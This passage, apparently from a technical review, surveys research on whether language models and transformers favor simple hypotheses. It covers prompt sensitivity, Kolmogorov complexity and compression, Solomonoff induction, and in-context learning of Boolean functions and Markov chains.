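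The order of the tasks also changed. For GPT-JT, a model with 6 billion parameters, sensitivity was 28 percent on SST-2 (movie reviews), 31 percent on RTE, 44 percent on MNLI and 49 percent on a test of common sense. RTE, one of the most sensitive tasks in 2021, was now close to SST-2. The number of possible answers (two, two, three and five) fits the new order better, since a model that guesses has more answers to switch between when a task offers more. These figures therefore reflect the model more than the tasks. Higher accuracy also does not always come with lower sensitivity. When three larger models wrote out their reasoning, average accuracy rose from 71 to 73 percent and sensitivity from 23 to 27 percent.

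In *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) changed the instructions and the order of the examples in the prompt. Across two models and ten datasets, answers that changed more often were also more often wrong, with average correlations between sensitivity and accuracy of −0.28 to −0.40. A model that favors one label regardless of the input can appear stable, and correcting for this bias roughly doubled the measured sensitivity.

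### Current models

Early reports found that language models were very sensitive to their prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for a version of Llama 2. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this sensitivity to rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompts. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5 when another language model judged its written answers.

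Accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change. In a human-graded sample, only 73 percent of questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompts. *perturber* (2026) found that one kind of small wording change altered about 50 answers per model but left accuracy almost the same, because newly correct answers offset the new errors.

These changes occur mostly where models are uncertain. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine open models on six datasets under 24 variations in prompts and settings. Accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variance in how often a model gave the same answer under all 24. On movie reviews, where accuracy was 95 to 97 percent, models gave the same answer under every variation for 81 to 94 percent of the reviews. If errors were independent, the expected figure would be 33 to 54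 percent. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found that when small edits to French questions made a correct answer wrong, the model had usually given the correct answer only slightly more probability than the runner-up.

Prompt sensitivity is therefore still associated with difficulty, but the difficulty probably causes the sensitivity, since changing the prompt easily changes an answer the model is unsure of. Block sensitivity was supposed to explain why a task is difficult.

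Models can also change their answers too rarely. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 programming problems and gave them to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one test, they swapped words such as "max" and "min", which should change the program. Only 54 percent of the resulting programs failed the original problem's tests, and this overstates how often the models adapted, because it also counts broken programs. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning did no better. Memorization probably contributed, since the models usually solved the original problem even after the researchers deleted much of its description. Hiding the function's name made the models more responsive to the swapped words.

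No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2021 analysis with current models, so it is unknown whether block sensitivity still predicts difficulty. The original tasks would be a poor test, because strong models now differ little on them. Harder tasks are a problem because the method needs a model that already solves them. Arithmetic and programming tasks avoid this problem, since a computer can work out the correct answer to every altered question without a language model's labels.

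## Pretrained language models and low-complexity sequences

Sensitivity describes how much an answer changes when the input changes. For a single sequence, such as a list of numbers written by a language model, researchers often measure simplicity by description length instead. GPT-3 gives much higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas than to those that need long ones, and some researchers take this as evidence that neural networks favor simplicity in general. But pretraining text is full of repetition and familiar patterns, so GPT-3 may have learned the preference from it.

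### Measuring description length

The main measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints a string x. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can run programs from one language in another. Most strings have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most about one n-bit string in 500,000 has a complexity of n − 20 or less.

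In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain that K cannot be computed because of the halting problem. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints x, one would have to run every shorter program, and there is no general method for determining which of them will ever stop.

Researchers therefore work with upper bounds. The length of any program that prints x is one, and so is the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used the compression program bzip2 to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. After they shuffled the data, bzip2 reduced it only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text.

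An upper bound on a string's complexity can completely fail to reflect a simple rule that generates the string. Three strings of a million bits serve as examples: 01 repeated 500,000 times, the binary digits of π, and a series of coin flips. The Python program print("01"*500000) produces the first string and has 18 characters, or 144 bits. A predictor that only copies finds the previous occurrence of the most recent bits and assigns 99 percent probability to the bit that followed them. An ideal code uses −log₂(p) bits for a symbol to which the predictor gave probability p, so a correct guess takes 0.0145 bits and a wrong one takes 6.6 bits.

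| String of a million bits | Short program | Code based on copying |
|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated | 144 bits | About 14,500 bits |
| Binary digits of π | A few thousand bits at most | About 3.3 million bits |
| Coin flips | Almost certainly about a million bits | About 3.3 million bits |

A learner that favored short programs would give the first two strings far more probability than the third, while the copying predictor favors only the first. A high probability for repeating sequences is therefore weak evidence that a model prefers simple rules.

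The constant also matters a great deal for short strings. The program `print("01"*50)` is 112 bits long, which is longer than the 100-bit string it prints.

### Number sequences scored by GPT-3

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem states that every learner gets half of the unseen examples right when averaged over all possible ways of labelling data with two classes. Goldblum and colleagues reply that nearly all of those labellings are incompressible, whereas real data compress well, so a single learner that favors low complexity could succeed on many problems. As partial support, they rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks designed for photographs still learned to make predictions from them.

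To test language models, the researchers needed sequences whose complexity they could calculate. They built formulas from the number 2, the position i in the sequence (starting at 0), and three operations: addition, multiplication, and division rounded down to a whole number (//). For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They listed all the small formulas and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The formula (2 × i)//2 gives 0, 1, 2, 3, but that sequence gets the complexity of the shorter formula i, which also produces it.

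They then computed the probability of each sequence under several versions of GPT-3, from the small Ada to Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters. They separated the numbers with commas and made each digit its own token. The score was the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct digits, cut off at 30 digits to avoid penalizing sequences with longer numbers.

Average probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. A model that guessed digits uniformly would give every sequence the same probability, 10⁻³⁰. The larger Davinci gave simple sequences higher probabilities than Ada did, and it became confident after fewer digits. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar effect of size in Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model. The large version chose the simpler of two continuations more consistently than the smaller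 versions did.

The GPT-3 result has at least two explanations that do not require a general preference for short formulas. First, longer formulas tend to produce larger numbers. For example, (2 + i) × i reaches three digits at its eleventh term, so predicting that term requires multiplication that GPT-3 often got wrong. Second, GPT-3 may have been more familiar with counting numbers, even numbers and squares, which appear all over the web. A better test would compare sequences that grow at the same rate and are equally rare in the training text.

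### Untrained and trained models

Untrained models have seen no text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 with random weights. In this test, they replaced the numbers with strings of two arbitrary tokens, which can be written as 0 and 1. They defined a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so a string of zeros has complexity 1 and 010101… has complexity 2.

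They first generated a million strings of length 10, each from a new set of random weights. Low-complexity strings were exponentially more likely than the rest. They then generated 100,000 strings of length 100 from each of several sources.

| Source of the strings | Mean complexity (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99–98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2 Base | 60.81 |
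| Trained GPT-2 Medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2 Large | 46.34 |

The coin and the untrained networks differ by only 0.36, which is highly statistically significant because there are so many strings. Training lowers the score by 37 to 52, over a hundred times as much.

The small difference may arise because the untrained network happens to favor one of the two tokens, rather than because it prefers patterns. A coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time also averages about 98.0 on this measure, because the start and end of its strings match more often by chance. The frequency of the string 0101010101 could distinguish the two explanations, since a biased coin produces it less often than a fair one, while a network that prefers repeated blocks should produce it more often.

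Teney and colleagues found more obvious repetition in untrained GPT-2 and suggested this could explain why trained language models repeat themselves. However, they always chose the most likely next token, so a slight preference can determine the whole sequence. Goldblum's figures indicate that most of the tendency to repeat appears during training.

The comparison cannot show whether the tendency to copy comes from the training text or the architecture. Text contains many repeated names and phrases, so copying lowers the loss. Attention also makes copying easy, since it can find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what came next. To separate the two causes, researchers could train the same transformer on text with very little repetition and an LSTM on ordinary text.

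Transformers do not always favor the simpler program when complexity is measured by the number of rules. *ALTA* (2024) presents a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights and compares two programs for parity. One goes through the string step by step and needs 7 rules. The other counts the ones and takes the remainder after dividing by 2, which needs 31 rules but fewer layers. Trained transformers behaved more like the 31-rule program. Needing few steps may matter more than having few rules because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

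### Language models as compressors

Arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts the next symbol into a compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first symbol a share equal to its probability. If A has a probability of 0.45 and comes first, the interval shrinks to 0–0.45, and the coder divides that interval in the same way for the second symbol. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole sequence. The interval's width is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the symbols that occurred, so the code's length in bits is about −log₂ of that product. Training a language model minimizes this same quantity.

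In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 2,048-byte pieces of text, images and speech. They compared Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, with standard compressors and with small transformers they trained only on Wikipedia.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1% | 68.6% | 38.5% | 100.1% |
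| FLAC (designed for audio) | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% | 107.2% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 224.0% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 100.8% |

The percentages give the compressed size as a share of the original. Chinchilla compressed images and speech better than the programs designed for them. The small transformer more than doubled the size of both because it assigned high probability to the wrong symbols, as the copying predictor did on coin flips.

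The small model did not compress images at all, which suggests that the transformer architecture alone does not produce a strong preference for simple data of every kind. The ability to find structure in unfamiliar data seems to come from model size, varied training text or both. The experiment cannot separate the two because Chinchilla was much larger and was trained on far more varied text.

These percentages also exclude the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so for one gigabyte of data, the weights and compressed data together are 140 times larger than the original. A language model's code length is therefore an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity only if the model counts as part of the programming language, a condition that *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states explicitly.

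### Training on the output of random programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor based on description length. It uses every program whose output begins with the data so far, weights each program of length L by 2^(−L), and predicts the next symbol by weighted vote. If a process with complexity K generates the data, the predictor's expected squared errors add up to at most K · ln 2, however long the sequence is. For a 100-bit process, the total is at most 69. The predictor is uncomputable for the same reason that K is.

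Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks toward this ideal in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained transformers, LSTMs and other recurrent networks to predict the outputs. Short programs come up more often in such a sample, so a network that learns to predict the data well also learns to give short programs more weight.

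Every network's loss was below an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, which the researchers calculated from the programs. They describe this bound as loose, so the networks may still have been far from the ideal. Losses were higher on the outputs of longer programs, and larger networks did better.

A second kind of data came from sources that choose each symbol based on a variable number of previous ones. This data allowed a stricter test because an optimal predictor exists for it. The largest transformer matched that predictor at the training length of 256 symbols, and the largest LSTM came close. At 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. So both architectures can learn a suitable preference from their data, and these results give no evidence that transformers have a special advantage in doing so.

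A trained network only approximates the ideal predictor, and a small average error may allow large errors on individual processes. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose average loss exceeds the ideal by a small amount η. They prove that its extra squared error, averaged over all processes according to their weights, is at most of order η. For a single process with a complexity of K bits, however, the extra error can be of order η · 2^K. This is because a predictor can guess at random after a rare opening sequence with little effect on its average loss, but if a process always starts with that sequence, the predictor will guess at random every time.

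This is a worst case, and Li and Teng do not measure how often real models come near it. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg reached the harsher conclusion in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) goes further and disputes that any learning method is universal.

### Generating and judging coin flips

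If language models simply favored the simplest output, they should imitate a coin badly, by repeating one side or alternating. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) asked several GPT models to generate flips of a coin with a stated probability of tails. They collected 200 sequences of 50 flips from each model for each of 13 probabilities.

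GPT-3.5 avoided long runs of the same side, as people do when they try to produce random sequences. A simple formula partly reproduced its behavior:

chance of tails = 2p − share of tails among the last five flips

Here p is the stated probability, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5 and four of the last five flips were tails, the chance of another tails is only 0.2. Long runs have very short descriptions, so avoiding them is the opposite of preferring the simplest sequence. Simple alternation did dominate when the prompt gave the probability as exactly 50 percent, but not at 49 or 51 percent.

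The sequences still varied less than real coin flips. They repeated many of the same subsequences, and those from most of the newer models scored low on compressed size and two other measures of complexity. ChatGPT's sequences scored higher than chance on two of the three. A single preference for short descriptions therefore does not explain the models' output, which depends on what they have learned about how a random sequence should look.

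In a second task, GPT-3.5 classified sequences as coming from a random or non-random process. As a repeating pattern grew longer, its answer switched sharply from "random" to "non-random". The theory of description length predicts a switch because a fair coin produces any particular sequence of n flips with probability 2^(−n), while a pattern with a K-bit description has weight 2^(−K) at every length. The pattern therefore becomes the better explanation once n exceeds K.

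Bigelow and colleagues argue that the switch is sharp because the model chooses one hypothesis instead of averaging over several. But averaging also produces a fairly sharp switch. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds of the pattern over a fair coin, so confidence in the pattern rises from 5 to 95 percent within about nine flips. The switch would have to be steeper than that to favor their explanation.

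### Writing the short program

Yoran and colleagues tested description length more directly by asking models for the shortest program that prints a given sequence. One of their examples has 74 bytes, or 592 bits, and consists mostly of simple runs such as 110, 113, 116. Gzip cannot shorten it, but a language model with arithmetic coding compresses it to 416 bits, and a program that specifies the runs takes 320 bits.

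The KoLMogorov Test uses 128-byte sequences of real data and synthetic sequences generated by random programs. The table gives the share of the models' programs that printed the right sequence.

| Model | Wikipedia text | DNA | 8-bit audio | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 50.3% | 36.4% | 44.7% |
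| SeqCoder-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 92.5% |

Even the correct programs from Llama and GPT-4o were longer on average than gzip's output. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, over 95 percent of the correct programs for real data just contained the input. SeqCoder, which they trained on a million pairs of sequences and programs, wrote programs 44 percent shorter than gzip's output on synthetic data but failed on everything else. It had learned the patterns of its training programs without gaining a general ability to find short descriptions.

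These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and coding ability has improved so much since then that their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The distinction behind the test still matters, since a model can give a sequence a high probability without being able to write down a rule for it.

### Newer tests against short-program predictors

Two studies from 2026 compare language models with predictors that weight programs by length. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) tests 26 open models on streams of digits from a class of about 178,000 programs. The benchmark is a simple code that uses only the frequency of each digit so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 cannot fall more than log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind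 this code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

Zenil and colleagues conclude that training on next-token prediction does not by itself produce a Solomonoff predictor. The measurements support a narrower conclusion, because the models assigned some probability to symbols that the programs never produce. This is reasonable for models trained on text, where a word or a line break can follow a few digits. Over 256 digits, the three best models' deficit also levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as a mixture's would if it gave the simple code a smaller weight.

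In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a very small machine. They used the results to calculate exactly what a predictor that favors short programs should predict after each piece of evidence. They tested 105 model configurations, including frontier systems.

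The models answered up to 92 percent of the questions correctly. But of the 46 configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the exact predictions than a baseline that chose 0, 1 or "end" uniformly at random. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the exact probabilities. As evidence accumulated, the models lost one correct answer for every two they gained, while the exact predictor lost one for every nine it gained.

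The prompts did not describe the machine, so a model could not know which programs were short on it. With programs of at most 13 instructions, the choice of language can easily outweigh the differences in length, as it does for the 100-bit string in Python. A model that favored short Python programs could therefore score badly. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that the gap reflects both a model's assumptions about programs and its skill at updating those assumptions, and they call for a version of the test in which the prompt describes the machine.

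## Which hypotheses transformers infer from examples in context

A language model can infer a rule from a few labelled examples in its prompt and apply it to a new input without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The examples usually fit many rules, so the model's answer depends on which rule it favors. Researchers study this preference under controlled conditions by training small networks only on such prompts.

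### Training a network to learn from examples

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) set out the standard experiment. For every training prompt, a program draws a new function from a fixed class, draws random inputs, and writes each input followed by its label. The transformer predicts each label from the pairs before it. Because the function changes from prompt to prompt, the weights have to encode a method for inferring the function from the examples. Transformers trained this way did about as well as specialized algorithms on linear functions and at least as well on decision trees.

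*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Boolean functions, including conjunctions such as "bit 2 is 1, bit 6 is 0 and bit 7 is 1". A conjunction can require each bit to be 1, require it to be 0 or ignore it, so there are 3^28, or about 23 trillion, conjunctions on 28 bits. A classic algorithm for learning conjunctions starts with every possible requirement and crosses out those that a positive example violates. After the positive examples 1011 and 1001, the remaining requirements are that bit 1 is 1, bit 2 is 0 and bit 4 is 1. The transformers needed about as many examples as this algorithm.

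The table gives the percentage accuracy on the last label in the prompt. Hyena is an attention-free network that uses long convolutions. The feedforward networks learned a single function by gradient descent from the same number of examples. The nearest-neighbor method copies the label of the most similar earlier input.

| Function class | Bits | Labels in prompt | Transformer | LSTM | Hyena | Feedforward | Nearest neighbor |
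|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 28 | 70 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 |
| Three "or" clauses joined by "and" | 28 | 100 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 79.6 |
| Majority of a hidden subset | 28 | 100 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 67.8 |
| Votes for and against, with a threshold | 28 | 70 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 89.6 | 77.1 |
| Parity of 2 hidden bits | 10 | 140 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
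| Parity of a hidden subset | 20 | 140 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 49.2 |
| Labels set by nearest neighbor | 10 | 100 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 85.5 | – | 100.0 |

Disjunctions, which need only one of their requirements to hold, gave almost the same results as conjunctions. Attention made little difference on most classes. It helped most in the last task, where the network has to find the earlier input most similar to the new one.

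Average sensitivity does not explain which classes are hard. Transformers stayed near chance on the parity of 2 bits, which has an average sensitivity of 2. They reached 91.5 percent accuracy on the majority task, where the hidden subsets contained about 8 bits on average, giving an average sensitivity slightly above 2. Transformers apparently struggle to identify the function from the prompt, rather than to compute it.

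Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the average correlation between two random functions from the same class predicted transformers' accuracy better. It was 95 percent for conjunctions, 21 percent for majorities and almost zero for parities. But it was also close to zero for weighted votes with small whole-number weights, on which transformers reached 86 percent accuracy.

### Parities in the prompt

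There are only 45 ways to choose 2 bits out of 10, so 140 random examples are almost certain to identify the right pair. But early in training, the gradients fell almost to zero and the transformers stopped improving.

*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure in transformers with up to 24 layers and a million training steps. Mamba, a newer network that carries a running state through the sequence, learned the task with two layers. A transformer with one Mamba block at the front learned it almost as efficiently. Park and colleagues suspect that the short convolution in Mamba, which mixes neighboring tokens, explains the difference. A running state alone can't explain it, because LSTMs also have one and failed.

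Ordinary transformers can learn the task too, if training includes other tasks. *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) again found that transformers trained only on parities of 2 bits learned nothing useful in a million steps. When a second kind of task, such as linear regression, filled half of each batch, they began to improve after 26,500 steps on average. With five other kinds, they needed only 2,300 steps, although parities made up just a sixth of the data. Parities of 3 bits showed the same pattern.

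During the long plateau before this improvement, the networks behaved like the best predictor that ignores the examples. That predictor guesses "odd" when the string has four, five or six ones, and "even" otherwise. With five ones, for example, 25 of the 45 possible pairs have odd parity. These guesses are right 55.5 percent of the time, which matches the roughly 55 percent accuracy that Kim and colleagues observed. To do better, a network must use the examples. Every task in the mixture requires this, and on some tasks it improves accuracy much sooner than on parity. Kim and colleagues also attribute the speedup to structure that the tasks share, though the plateau for one task, based on random automata, did not get shorter.

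The failure on parities therefore comes from training on one kind of task, not from a limit of the architecture. The same may be true of PARITY learned through weight updates, but these experiments do not test that.

### More informative examples

Bhattamishra and colleagues also began prompts with a teaching sequence, a shortest list of examples that only one function in the class fits. For the conjunction "bit 1 is 1 and bit 3 is 0" on four bits, four examples are enough:

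| Input | Label | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | Bits 2 and 4 can be 0 |
| 1101 | 1 | Bits 2 and 4 can also be 1, so they do not matter |
| 0000 | 0 | Bit 1 must be 1 |
| 1010 | 0 | Bit 3 must be 0 |

For the parity of k hidden bits, the sequence has k inputs, each with a single 1 at one of the hidden positions. After training on such prompts, transformers labelled all later inputs correctly for every function class tested, including sparse parities. These sequences show the hidden positions directly, so the obstacle with random examples must be finding those positions.

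The method a transformer learned depended on its training prompts. Networks that had never seen teaching sequences for conjunctions could not use them, and networks that had always received one in training did poorly without it. A single network trained on an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt did nearly as well as possible on both.

Intermediate steps also make the search easier. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added the running parity of the hidden bits after each input, so that each step involves only one new position. With 7 hidden bits out of 15, the network chooses among at most 15 positions at each step instead of among 6,435 subsets. After training on about 122 parities, transformers got more than 95 percent of answers right on the thousands they had not seen. In a smaller version with 2 hidden bits out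 of 10, transformers trained without the steps did only slightly better than chance on new parities, no matter how many they had trained on.

### Pretrained models and nearest neighbors

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested three large language models that were not trained specifically on Boolean prompts. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 written examples of conjunctions and majorities. With inputs of up to 7 bits, all three did at least as well as the nearest-neighbor method, and GPT-4 did slightly better than that method even with 15 bits. On parities, the models beat chance and roughly matched nearest neighbor.

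These results are less impressive because the inputs are short and often repeat. By the 50th random example, the chance that the current input has already appeared is 79 percent with 5 bits and 32 percent with 7. A model can then copy the earlier label without inferring any rule. The nearest-neighbor method has the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but high accuracy alone is weak evidence of which hypothesis the model inferred.

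An experiment with GPT-2 suggests how a model could do this. Researchers froze its weights and trained only new input and output layers. The model then carried out the nearest-neighbor method almost perfectly, and 8 to 10 of its attention heads put most of their weight on the label of the most similar earlier input. A frozen transformer with random weights did little better than chance, so pretraining on text must have produced the mechanism. On conjunctions, the frozen GPT-2 did somewhat better than nearest neighbor but much worse than a fully trained transformer.

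### When a simple and a complex rule both fit

A prompt shows which rule a transformer prefers only if it fits several rules that give different next answers. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) produced such prompts with Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last few symbols. With three symbols, a chain of order 1 has 3 sets of probabilities, one for each possible last symbol, while a chain of order 3 has 27, one for each combination of the last three. Every chain of order 1 is also a chain of order 3 in which all combinations ending in the same symbol have the same probabilities.

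The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on sequences of 300 symbols, half from random order-1 Markov chains and half from random order-3 chains. On new sequences from order-3 chains, its predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the last three symbols earlier in the sequence, but on sequences from order-1 chains, they matched how often each symbol had followed the last symbol alone. The network could have used the last three symbols in both cases, but in a short sequence most three-symbol combinations occur too rarely for reliable estimates.

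In the regression version, the label is a weighted sum of d input numbers, and in half of the training prompts the second half of the weights is zero. When d = 20 and a prompt has 15 examples whose labels depend only on the first 10 inputs, infinitely many sets of 20 weights fit perfectly, but only one of them uses just those 10 inputs. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of this simpler solution than to those of the solution with the smallest norm.

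### The Bayesian argument

Bayes' rule favors the simpler class in these cases even if both classes are equally likely at the start. Take inputs of three bits and two classes of functions. The narrow class has three functions, each of which copies one of the bits. The broad class has all 256 Boolean functions, including those three. The prompt contains four examples:

001 → 0, 010 → 0, 110 → 1, 101 → 1

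In the narrow class, only the function that copies the first bit fits, so a random member produces these labels with probability 1/3. In the broad class, the examples fix four of the eight outputs and leave 2⁴ = 16 functions, so the probability is 16/256 = 1/16. The odds in favor of the narrow class are therefore

(1/3) / (1/16) = 16/3 ≈ 5.3

This gives the narrow class a probability of 84 percent. For the new input 011, the narrow class predicts 0, and the broad class is split evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of a 0 is therefore 0.84 + 0.16/2 = 0.92.

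The narrow class is favoured because it divides its probability among fewer labellings. There are 16 ways to label four inputs. The broad class gives each one a probability of 1/16, while the narrow class gives 1/3 to each of three labellings and 0 to the rest. Each new example that matches the first bit doubles the odds for the narrow class, but a single mismatch rules that class out.

For Markov chains, Deora and colleagues use a standard approximation for long sequences. With V symbols and a sequence X of length T,

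log P(X | order s) ≈ (fit of the best chain of order s) − ½ · V^s · (V − 1) · log T

The fit is the log-probability of the sequence under the chain. With three symbols and T = 300, the penalty is 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3. If the sequence comes from an order-1 chain, both orders fit about equally well, so order 1 scores higher because its penalty is smaller. If it comes from an order-3 chain, order 3's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with log T, so order 3 eventually scores higher. At 300 symbols the approximation exaggerates the gap between the penalties, because each of the 27 combinations of three symbols occurs only about 11 times.

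The regression case is more extreme. With more than d/2 noiseless examples, random weights on all d inputs have zero probability of producing labels that half of the inputs can fit exactly. So if half of the inputs do fit the labels exactly, the ideal predictor assigns all its probability to the simpler class.

These calculations describe an ideal predictor. Deora and colleagues assume that a transformer with enough training data approximates this predictor, and their measurements support the assumption for the two orders used in training. The argument doesn't explain how the transformer learns this approximation through gradient descent.

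### Next-token loss as a description length

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from data compression in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*. The network predicts each label from the examples before it. As in arithmetic coding, a label that the network gave probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to encode. Next-token training minimizes the total number of bits, which is called the prequential code length.

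For the four labels above, a predictor that starts with equal belief in the two classes pays

0.78 + 1.00 + 0.35 + 0.21 = 2.34 bits

This is also −log₂ of the labels' probability under the two classes combined, ½ · 1/3 + ½ · 1/16. A predictor that uses only the broad class has a loss of one bit per label, or 4 bits in total. Training on prompts from both classes therefore rewards the network for favoring the narrow class to exactly the degree that Bayes' rule does.

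The total covers both the rule and the data. An efficient description of a data set states the rule, then whatever the rule doesn't determine. In this example, the rule determines every label, so someone who already knew it would need no bits for the labels. The 2.34 bits come from having to find the rule. A complex rule takes more examples to identify, so more of the early labels take many bits to encode. Minimizing the total thus favors learners that quickly find simple rules that fit the data.

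A complete description would also have to include the learner, which for a transformer means all its weights. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that training on many tasks keeps the learner from memorizing any one of them. But a trained network can still strongly favor some patterns over others, and "simple" then means whatever was common in its training tasks. Neither this argument nor the evidence from number sequences therefore shows that transformers generally prefer short programs.

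To test the role of the training objective, the researchers trained the same architecture to predict labels already in the prompt. The network had to compress the examples into a short summary first, so it could not look the labels up. With 15 noisy examples of a straight line or a cubic curve, this network fitted the noise with needlessly complicated curves, while the network trained to predict the next label found simpler curves closer to the true one. With long prompts, the difference disappeared.

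The advantage also depends on the task being familiar. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, GPT-4 did far worse than small networks trained on the game, and worse than a baseline that used only how often each answer had occurred in the prompt.

### Architecture or training mixture

Deora and colleagues found that transformers trained only on order-3 chains did not prefer the simpler rule. These networks still used the last three symbols on sequences from order-1 chains, and the result was the same for regression. The Bayesian account predicts this, because a class that never occurs in training has a prior probability of zero. LSTMs trained on both orders also learned to choose between them, although they had to be much larger than the transformers. The preference within a prompt thus comes mainly from the mixture of training tasks, while the architecture affects how easily a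 network learns it.

Transformers can learn to infer the simpler hypothesis even when only a small share of their training tasks are simple. In the three-bit example, if nine out of ten training prompts come from the broad class, the odds for the narrow class after four examples are 0.59 instead of 5.3, but one more example raises them above 1. In sequences of hundreds of symbols, such a prior has practically no effect. Deora and colleagues varied the share of order-1 chains from 10 to 90 percent, and the transformers learned to use only the last symbol on those chains even when the share was very low.

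Mixtures with mostly order-1 chains caused more trouble. As the share of order-1 chains grew, the networks took longer to learn the order-3 statistics, and in the most unbalanced mixtures they treated both kinds of sequence much like order-1 chains. The prior can't explain this, since an order-3 chain can usually be identified within 300 symbols even if only a tenth of the sequences are order-3. Larger batches, which contain more order-3 sequences per step, reduced the problem, so it is a difficulty of training. Here the tendency to learn simple rules first does seem to come from the network and its optimizer.

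The networks also had trouble with levels of complexity missing from their training. A transformer trained on orders 1 and 3 treated order-4 chains as order 3. Its predictions on order-2 chains fell between the statistics for two and three symbols. A transformer with a general preference for the simplest sufficient rule would have selected order 2.

Abedsoltan and colleagues found a similar gap in parities of 3 hidden bits out of 10. When they removed every parity whose second hidden position was 5 from training, accuracy on those parities was 46 percent, no better than chance. When they instead removed parities that contained both positions 4 and 6, accuracy on them was 96 percent, because the training data still included each position separately. A transformer can recombine parts of rules from its training, but it may not infer a rule that contains an unfamiliar part, even if the rule is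 simple.

### Ambiguous prompts for language models

The training mixture of a large language model is too varied for such calculations, so researchers can only observe which rules the model tends to follow. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples in which the label matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits, and asked it to label an input on which the two rules disagree. Across inputs of 5 to 7 bits, with 50 prompts per setting, GPT-4's answers mostly followed the first bit.

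The result fits a preference for simplicity but is weak evidence for the Bayesian explanation. With 5 bits, 5 functions copy a single bit and 10 take the majority of three bits, so counting functions favors copying by only 2 to 1. The simple rule always used the first bit, which may stand out for other reasons. Copying a bit also has lower average sensitivity than taking a majority (1 against 1.5), so the test cannot distinguish a preference for short descriptions from one for low sensitivity.

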